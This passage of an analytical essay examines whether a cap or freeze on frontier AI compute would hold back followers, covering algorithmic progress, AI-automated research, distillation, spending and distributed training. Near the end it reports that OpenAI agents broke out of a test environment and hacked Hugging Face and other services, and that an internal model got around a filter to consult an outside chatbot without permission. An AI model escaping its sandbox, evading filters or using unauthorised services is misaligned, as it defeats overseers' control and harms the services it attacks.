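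With a ratio near 1, β is about the same as λ, so it is close to 1 if doubling all research inputs doubles the speed of research, and close to 0.5 if much of the extra effort is duplication. The table therefore uses these two values. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the same inputs produced about twice as much growth, so the ratio is about 2.1 and β is 0.48 even when λ is 1. In that case the follower could close the 132-fold gap in a little over eight years with no additional compute.

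β could also be higher. Epoch AI thinks existing estimates exaggerate what research effort achieves, because they credit it with gains from using known scale-dependent methods in larger training runs. Correcting for this lowers the ratio and raises β.

The speedrun offers a rough check. Relative to the original 45-minute program, the record program was 15 times as fast in January 2025 and 35 times as fast in June 2026. The gain was 14 times the original speed over the first year or less, and another 20 times the original speed over the next 17 months, which is also about 14 per year. The formula gives a constant yearly increase when β = 1. This is weak evidence, because the number of contributors changed, their experimental compute wasn't fixed, and a single small task may run out of improvements sooner than the whole field.

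### Adding researchers

So far the model assumes that more researchers don't help unless they have more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

α is the share of research effort that comes from people, about 0.67 for OpenAI. If experimental compute stays fixed and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, methods still improve by about 35% a year in the long run. With β = 1, the follower then closes the 132-fold gap in about 12 years instead of 105. But by then the field would have more than 200 times as many researchers, all working on the original number of chips.

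The equation may be wrong about what so many people could achieve, because in it extra labour can always make up for missing compute at the same rate. In practice, researchers who have run out of chips may have little to do except think about old results. Whether labour can replace compute is one of the least settled questions in this field, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure it as inconclusive.

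Hiring 200 times as many human researchers is unrealistic, but copying software is easy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by people, and that overall research effort will grow far faster once the two are comparable. Much of the growth in AI work comes from larger training runs and more chips, which a cap would restrict, so the argument applies less strongly to a capped field. But better methods also make AI systems more capable and cheaper to run, and these gains would continue under a cap.

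### What AI systems contribute to research

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (June 2025) tested whether AI agents built on models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could reproduce each of the speedrun's human-set records, starting from the one before. The agents usually fell short of the human speedup, even with a detailed explanation of the code changes.

Within a year, AI agents were setting records themselves. The first three to do so cut the record time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The June 2026 record, which also came from a project to have AI improve AI, was 3% faster than the one before. *Aster* made its gain by rewriting the low-level code that moves data around the chip, without changing how the model learns.

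In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect reports on its own work with two coding agents, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. For two weeks in spring 2026, the agents worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. They could change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and related settings. They ran about 10,000 experiments and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

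They used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200, which is similar to the H100, and improved on the human record by 2%. That is roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 500 times the compute used in the Transformer paper. But eight chips could do the same work in ten weeks, so a hardware cap as strict as the one Barnett considered would not have prevented it.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods that people had already published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. One of the best methods came from a human contributor's repository, and an agent noticed it only after a restart. The staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or get a stalled agent going again. The agents ran many experiments but showed very little of the originality needed to produce another advance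 like the Transformer.

AI companies report larger effects on their own research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures research progress, since lines of code and compute are inputs, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain.

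### Whether the process could sustain itself

If AI systems improve methods, and better methods produce better AI systems, progress might speed up without any additional compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is the outcome that would do most damage to a compute cap, because the limited input would no longer be the one that matters. In their model it happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

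- the return to research, which is the ratio λ/β when all research inputs count together
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when the efficiency of methods rises by 1%

A 1% rise in capability here means a rise of 0.01 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The first quantity is about 1 and the third is about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

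To estimate how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. At that rate the feedback is "not currently strong enough", and they think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high. They add that the feedback has been getting stronger.

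This conclusion assumes that methods improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to 7% per point. A fourfold productivity gain would then exceed the threshold. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's survey range, is about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The conclusion is therefore less secure if methods are improving as fast as many researchers now think. However, staff may exaggerate their productivity gains, which would make it more secure.

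Feedback could also be strong for a while and then fade. Suppose training needs two steps and AI can speed up only one of them. Once that step takes almost no time, speeding it up further barely shortens training. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double its speed. The speedrun records that AI systems have set so far come largely from improvements of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in an appendix, where better methods help only as long as training compute grows with them. In that case, capability stops rising under a fixed cap, however good the automated researchers are.

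In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Epoch AI's reviewer doesn't rule out a runaway acceleration, but he also doubts it will happen because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck.

### A freeze above or below the level that can do research

Feedback can matter for a cap even if it isn't self-sustaining. Under a compute ceiling, better methods produce more capable systems, which make further research easier. This offsets some of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so it has the same effect in the model as a lower β. With a return to research of 1, a productivity gain of 9% per point reduces β by a little over half, and one of 4% reduces it by a little over a quarter.

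The table shows how long the follower, with fixed compute, would then need to close the 132-fold gap. These numbers are again illustrations. They assume that a gain in staff productivity raises research effort by the same amount, which overstates the increase when experiments also need chips.

| Productivity gain over 16 index points | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 105 years |
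| Twofold | 11 years | 36 years |
| Fourfold | 7 years | 14 years |

A freeze on capability would break this loop if governments could enforce it, because the AI systems doing the research could not get better. They would still provide labour at their existing level. With β = 1 and α = 0.67, a one-time, permanent doubling of research labour speeds up progress by about 55%, which shortens the 105 years to 67. Developers could add labour by running more copies, but their chips limit how many they can run.

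The date of the freeze therefore makes a lasting difference. If governments had frozen AI in early 2025, researchers behind the frontier would have kept tools with little proven value for this work. A freeze in mid-2026 would have left them with agents that can run thousands of experiments and refine other people's ideas. If the freeze came once AI could also generate good new ideas, every follower able to run such a system would have the equivalent of a large research staff, including those who could never have hired one. Legal limits on research would also be harder to enforce, since they would have to cover software as well as a few thousand specialists.

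Keeping AI at the tool level might not prevent this. Aguirre's definition allows systems that combine autonomy with great skill in a narrow field, and an agent that only improves training methods could be such a system. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in methods needs only this narrow ability to accelerate. An AI system that is no use as a lawyer or manager could still find the improvements that let a small developer pass the frozen frontier.

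## How much of catching up is copying from the leader

The progress measured as followers catch up includes whatever they learned from each new, stronger model. If most of that progress came from this learning, freezing the frontier would hold them back even if they had the chips and the freedom to do research.

### The case for dependence

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese AI companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat pulling them but never overtakes it.

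Besides training on the leader's outputs, followers can read its papers and hire its staff, who know which experiments failed. Once the leader has released a product, followers can also use their scarce compute to pursue a goal they know they can reach.

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, suggests how much it can help to know that an approach works. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 but hid the full chains of reasoning, so others couldn't simply train on them. Less than three months later, according to Mint's *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world*, both DeepSeek and Alibaba had released reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". He has an interest in saying so, and we don't know how long the two companies would have taken without o1, or whether they had already started.

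Leaders also influence what followers choose to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports a source's claim that DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had never appeared, though it quotes no document to support this. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Some Chinese executives also worry about dependence. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap with the leader but would make it hard to overtake them. Another report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

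Under a freeze, followers would keep the knowledge they already have, such as that reasoning models work, and could still read the old papers. A halt at named laboratories might even lead some of their staff to join followers. But the leaders would no longer demonstrate what is possible next, so learning from them would speed followers up only until they reached the frozen frontier.

### How distillation works

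Suppose a developer wants a small model to predict the missing word in "She poured the tea into the ...". Ordinary training text shows one word, perhaps "cup". A larger model, the teacher, might give "cup" a probability of 70%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 10%. The developer then trains the small model, the student, to give the same probabilities. Each example now contains more information, because it also shows the student which other words would have been reasonable.

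If p is the probability the teacher gives each word and q is the student's, training tries to minimise

−Σ p ln q

where the sum runs over all possible words. This is smallest when q equals p for every word. A perfect student therefore reproduces the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train. Under Aguirre's counting rule, which adds the teacher's compute to the student's, DistilBERT's total would be about 103% of BERT's, so it would have saved no compute.

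A company that distils a rival's commercial model usually sees only the text of its answers. The company sends the model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to write similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. That model learned from DeepSeek's own most powerful model, so its improvement shows how well distillation can work but isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied another company.

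### What a student learns from a frozen teacher

If the leader stops advancing but keeps selling access, followers can keep collecting its models' answers, though their gains shrink like those of the dependent follower in the earlier example. They may even level off some way below the leader. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap in ability. Starting from a better base model helped more than training on more answers.

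A student model can still surpass its teacher if it has another source of information. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in only 5% of its attempts, and a program supplies the information the teacher lacks by checking which attempts are correct. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A student trained only on the correct solutions may then solve such problems most of the time.

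The extra information can also come from the student's own earlier training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, it then performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its teacher but below what GPT-4 can do with correct labels. GPT-4 had already learned much more than the teacher, and the poor labels mainly specified which task to do.

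Repeatedly training new models on the previous model's outputs doesn't necessarily produce unlimited gains. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) had an image classifier label 300 million pictures, trained a student on them, then used the student as the next teacher. Their largest network reached 87.6% accuracy after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, with each round adding less than the one before. The students beat their teachers with help from larger networks, more pictures and a set of correct labels.

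### What American companies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. It claimed that the rapid advances of such laboratories depend "in significant part" on American models. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

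Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with much larger numbers. An exchange here is one request and the model's response.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
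| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Alibaba's alleged total is about 190 times the 800,000 examples that improved DeepSeek's small model. But these counts measure how much data the companies collected, which is weak evidence of how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these, but it gives no figures. Because it competes with the accused companies and favours restricting their access to chips, outsiders need independent evidence of how much distillation helped.

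The US government has gone further. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called Chinese distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Michael Kratsios of the White House had earlier been more careful, saying that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

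China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry has a point about the technique. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). None of this shows whether a particular company broke another's terms of service, or how much it gained.

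### What others have been able to establish

Public documents confirm that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples from them to train an Alibaba model. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. These projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns.

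The same review cites a US official who said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement.

Similarities between models are weaker evidence of deliberate copying than they look, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text that models can learn from. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on reasoning, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the last stage of pre-training its base model. It acknowledged that the web pages it used contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the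 base model may have learned from them indirectly.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. If so, anyone who tested those models through the companies' own services could have been testing Claude part of the time, which would affect measurements of the gap. Evaluators can avoid the problem by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

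The regression by Mertens and colleagues offers a partial, independent check. It estimates how efficiently each company uses compute, including any gain from teacher models. Relative to small developers, Microsoft got 60.5 times as much out of its compute, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on text generated by OpenAI's models. Its high figure fits the idea that a strong teacher saves a lot of compute, particularly for small models. But the estimates also include the effects of data quality and engineering skill, and the data end in March 2025, before the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

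Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Even if he is right, his estimate doesn't measure how Chinese companies would do alone, because they would still have papers, former employees of the leaders and new products to imitate. Hardware may also explain much of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, puts US computing power at about 16 times China's.

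Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test. Hindustan Times reports that they cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%, though Anthropic doubts the effect will last. If Chinese models depend heavily on fresh outputs, their lag should grow in 2027. The lags published by December 2026 show no clear jump, but developers could have trained the models measured on data they had already collected.

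### Learning without a stronger teacher

Reinforcement learning can improve a model by checking its answers instead of having it copy a teacher model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was the first prominent open demonstration of this with a large language model. DeepSeek started with a base model trained only to predict text and had it attempt each mathematics or programming problem several times. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones or ran the code, and training made the better attempts more likely. At this stage, DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions from people or other models.

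The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. This was just below the 74.4% scored by the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, the model it followed. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages.

DeepSeek also compared the two ways of learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. When trained on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, it scored 72.6%, still below R1's own 79.8%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond existing limits may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

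*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) casts serious doubt on how much reinforcement learning adds. Models trained with it solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when given enough attempts, often a few hundred. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, whereas distillation from a stronger model let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. If this held at every scale, a follower without a stronger model to distill from would soon reach the limits of its base model.

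Later work suggests that it doesn't always hold. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1, a stronger model.

Developers may not need to collect the problems either. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent programming tasks and solve them, while a program checked the answers. A version with 7 billion parameters improved by about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests, without outside problems or solutions. The best models of the time could already do well on these tests, so the experiment shows that a model can improve itself from a low level, but not whether one at the frontier can.

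The leaders themselves provide better evidence about the frontier. Hindustan Times points out that they have no more advanced models to distil and have used up most of the text on the internet. They increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which now takes more than half of American companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and their models have kept improving. A follower that reached the frozen frontier would be in much the same position, and could use the same methods if it could pay for them. It would progress more slowly than before, because it would have to find out for itself what it used to be able to copy.

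The method works best where a program can check the result quickly. Checking is easy in mathematics and much of programming, and easiest in games, whose rules determine who won. It is hard in running a company or judging a policy, where results may take years and have many causes. A follower without a teacher could therefore pass the frozen frontier in some fields well before others.

### How copying changes the date and the pace

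We can extend the earlier example, in which the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower stays 8 points behind. Suppose the follower gets part of its monthly gain from its own research, at a constant rate, and the rest by copying a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If half of its present gain comes from copying, it earns 1 point a month by itself and copies an eighth of the gap. After the leader stops, the copied part shrinks with the gap while the other part continues. If s is the share that comes from copying today, and the gap closes continuously, the follower reaches the frozen leader after

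T = 4 × (−ln(1 − s)) / s months

| Share of present gains from copying | Months to reach the frozen leader | Points gained per month afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Half | 5.5 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 0.2 |
| All | never | 0 |

A follower that gets nine-tenths of its gains by copying would still reach the frozen frontier in under a year, but it would then advance at a tenth of its former pace. This example fits a well-funded company a few months behind. A university group would take far longer, and the follower's own research might slow as ideas get harder to find. Still, a freeze would keep a follower below the leader for long only if copying accounted for nearly all of its progress. The public evidence doesn't support a share that high, since DeepSeek and others have produced methods of their own, such as a more efficient form of attention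 (the step in which a Transformer compares words). But nobody has measured how much of followers' progress comes from copying, so how fast they would advance past the frontier is much less certain than when they would reach it.

The fastest measured rates therefore apply only up to the frozen level. These include DistilBERT's thirty- to fortyfold saving and Scher's 16- to 60-fold yearly fall, since his method doesn't try to exclude distilled models. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year also belongs mostly in this group, because it covers every kind of training and data. But the rate needn't fall to near zero beyond the frontier. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

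It is harder to tell how much of the 3.5-fold yearly gain shared across developers comes from copying. Mertens and colleagues attribute a company's lasting advantage from better teacher models to that company, so the shared figure excludes it. But if the whole field began training on stronger models' outputs at about the same time, the resulting gain would be counted as shared progress. That part of the shared gain would then disappear beyond the frozen level.

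The threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* should carry over better, because most of its data predate the large-scale use of chatbot answers for training. The doubts about scale and about differences between laboratories still apply. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods added about 0.3 points a year on their scale to the most capable models. This is the best guide to progress beyond the frontier, because those models had no stronger public model to learn from. However, their developers had growing budgets for experiments, so a follower with fewer chips might advance more slowly.

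These limits apply to whichever follower is in front. Once one developer passes the frozen leader and sells access to its model or publishes the weights, everyone else again has a better model to copy from. They can then catch up at the faster rates until they reach the new leader's level.

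## Chips, money and developers outside the cap

A developer outside the cap can also overtake a frozen leader by spending more. If it can repeat the leader's largest training run and then do a bigger one, it doesn't need to invent anything or copy another model's answers. Unlike falling compute requirements, heavy spending threatens only a cap that leaves some developers out, such as a halt at named laboratories.

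### Overtaking with money alone

In the formula for catching up, tripling spending counts as much as a threefold improvement in methods. Suppose the follower that starts 132 times behind never improves its methods but triples its spending every year, while chips give it 30% more computation per dollar each year. It catches up in 3.6 years, the same time it took with a flat budget and methods that improved threefold a year. But its last training run now has to be as large as the leader's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of about 10²⁵.

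Such a run is expensive but affordable for a large company. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes roughly 350 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate assumed for DeepSeek-V3, that costs $700 million, about 1% of Z.ai's market value in July 2026. A hundred thousand H100s would finish the run in just under five months. Failed experiments and staff would add to the cost.

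Some companies outside the cap wouldn't have to catch up. If the US government halted only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, xAI could carry on, and the 5 × 10²⁶ figure comes from its Grok 4 training run.

A newcomer would have to wait for its chips. Epoch AI gives rough estimates of how long each way of getting more compute takes.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
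|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A developer can rent enough chips for a training run of around 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the scale of DeepSeek-V3's but 500 times smaller than Grok 4's. Using a hundred thousand chips usually requires a new data centre, though xAI built one in 122 days. A rich newcomer using today's methods could therefore match the frontier frozen by the cap in about two years.

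Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps and check the returns before each new one, which slows all developers down. If a cap stopped the leader from advancing, investors could more easily judge the returns from funding developers behind it, because the leader's sales would show what a model at that level earns. They would have no such evidence for models beyond the frontier.

### How much of frontier performance is compute

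Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. They compare the best model in the first part of their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% and training compute rose almost 5,000-fold. The score gain equals 2.5 points on the stretched scale used in their equation, and it breaks down as follows.

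| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Better methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |

(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size.

Mertens and colleagues infer that developers who can't get more compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. This is true while the leader's compute keeps growing. If it stops, the same result suggests that a follower with money can buy most of what it lacks. A follower that can't buy more has to rely on better methods and cheaper chips. Mertens and colleagues also expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate, which supports a ceiling that covers everyone.

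I would not rely heavily on the 80–90% figure. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores. The frontier figure depends on a few models, and the compute for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. That estimate is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 points to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main driver.

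A regression in the study's appendix raises a more serious doubt. Among the larger half of the models from major developers, ten times more compute adds 0.47 points instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Shared improvements in methods are worth about a 50-fold increase in compute in this group, compared with a 7.5-fold increase in the whole sample. These estimates are imprecise because the group has only 61 models, but they suggest that spending on compute adds less at the frontier than the headline figure implies. Including the ten reasoning models that the study left out also lowers the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor.

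### Who has the chips

80,000 Hours reports that the United States has sixteen times as much AI computing power as China. That total includes the computing power of many companies that a halt at named laboratories wouldn't cover. If the three halted laboratories used half of the American total, the remaining American companies would still have eight times as much as all of China, so the first developer to pass the halted laboratories would probably be American.

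If the US government capped every American company, the obvious developers outside the cap would be Chinese. They have less money and fewer chips than the American companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. American export controls limit the chips they can legally buy, and replacing those chips with Chinese ones is hard. Barnett points out that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

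If China's compute stock grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's, it would match today's American stock in three and a half years. With flat spending and chips that improve by 30% a year, it would take more than ten years. But China could train one very large model without matching that total. A single company or state project with a hundred thousand H100s, or the equivalent in Chinese chips, could repeat Grok 4's training run.

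Chinese developers already do better than their share of the chips suggests. When frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a sixteenfold gap would put them about 21 months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the actual lag at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Efficient methods may explain some of the difference between 13 to 14 months and 21. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than sixteenfold.

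Export controls mainly target China, so European developers are limited more by money. Cheaper hardware slowly eases that limit. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the $700 million run would cost about $50 million in ten years, or $13 million at Epoch AI's newer figure of 49%. Many companies could pay either price, but a typical university group could not.

### What a cap would do to the price of chips

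A cap could slow the fall in chip prices. Chipmakers develop new generations of chips because they expect to sell huge numbers of them, including to the leading laboratories. If those laboratories could no longer train larger models, chipmakers might invest less. Prices would take time to respond, since most factories and data centres already under construction would still be finished.

The effect might also be small, because a ceiling like Aguirre's leaves the leaders free to buy chips for experiments and for serving customers. Customers of a halted laboratory might move to its competitors, who would then need more chips.

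A halt could put idle chips on the market within months. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, which would pay for about seven training runs the size of Grok 4's at $2 per chip-hour. A halted laboratory might rent out that capacity to companies outside the cap, or it might keep the chips to run its existing models for more customers, in which case little would reach the market. Export controls would still prevent the laboratory from legally selling the best chips to China.

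The table shows how these changes would affect the follower that starts 132 times behind and has a flat budget. The sizes of the changes are assumptions.

| Effect on the chip market | Years to draw level, methods improving threefold a year | Years to draw level, methods standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 19 |
| Price of chip time halves once | 3.1 | 16 |
| Chips improve 10% a year instead of 30% | 4.1 | 51 |
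| Both | 3.5 | 44 |

If methods keep improving quickly, the sale of idle chips nearly cancels the delay from slower chip development. If governments also managed to stop research on methods, slower chip development would add decades of delay, and the sale of idle chips would remove only a few years of it.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers who can't afford a large data centre might pool chips in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this. In distributed training, one organisation uses several data centres that it owns or controls, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and no central party runs the process, though no project has yet become fully decentralised.

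Chips in one building exchange data constantly over links much faster than the internet. To train a model across several sites, developers usually give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data. Each copy learns separately for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. Newer methods reduce the communication needed by as much as 500-fold. The sites training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

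By mid-2025 Prime Intellect and another start-up, Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using computers on several continents linked by ordinary internet connections. These models did worse on tests than others of their size, although their makers were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

Kryś and colleagues emphasise that pooling chips changes how developers can use compute, but a model still needs the same number of operations. Their example of a large volunteer network is Folding@home, a scientific computing project that had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, nominally as fast as about a thousand H100s. At full speed, the network would need 16 years to perform the operations in Grok 4's training run. Kryś and colleagues warn that scientific computing is very different from training AI, so the comparison is only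 rough. It still suggests that volunteers would struggle to match a frozen frontier without much better methods.

The largest companies can also use every technique that helps the volunteers, and they have faster chips, with memory that can account for nearly half a chip's cost. Distributed training therefore probably matters most for a company or government that has plenty of chips across several sites but no single site with enough power. It can also make a large training run harder for inspectors to notice.

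### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped part of its training in 2026, which offers a very limited test of what happens when a leader halts. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

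On 20 September an internal OpenAI model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a filter and consulted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

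OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still described the company as pacing development and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when they needed more safety work. Holding back a release doesn't undo the training, and the developer may go on using the model internally. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, similarly thinks that research itself is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

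These pauses were too short to show whether followers would overtake the leaders. A follower whose effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year gains about 4% in 11 days, which is too small to notice against a 132-fold gap. Published lags between leaders and followers differ by months depending on the tests, so nobody could detect such a small change in them either. Any model a competitor released during those 11 days must have been nearly finished at the start.

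A cap of several years could also lead investors to move their money to companies outside it, staff to follow, and those companies to order chips and build data centres. Nobody had much reason to do this when OpenAI expected to resume within weeks. The pauses didn't test the market for idle chips either, because OpenAI kept using its compute for other work. A useful test would have to last longer than the one to two years it usually takes to build a data centre.

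### Whether a slower leader would lose its lead
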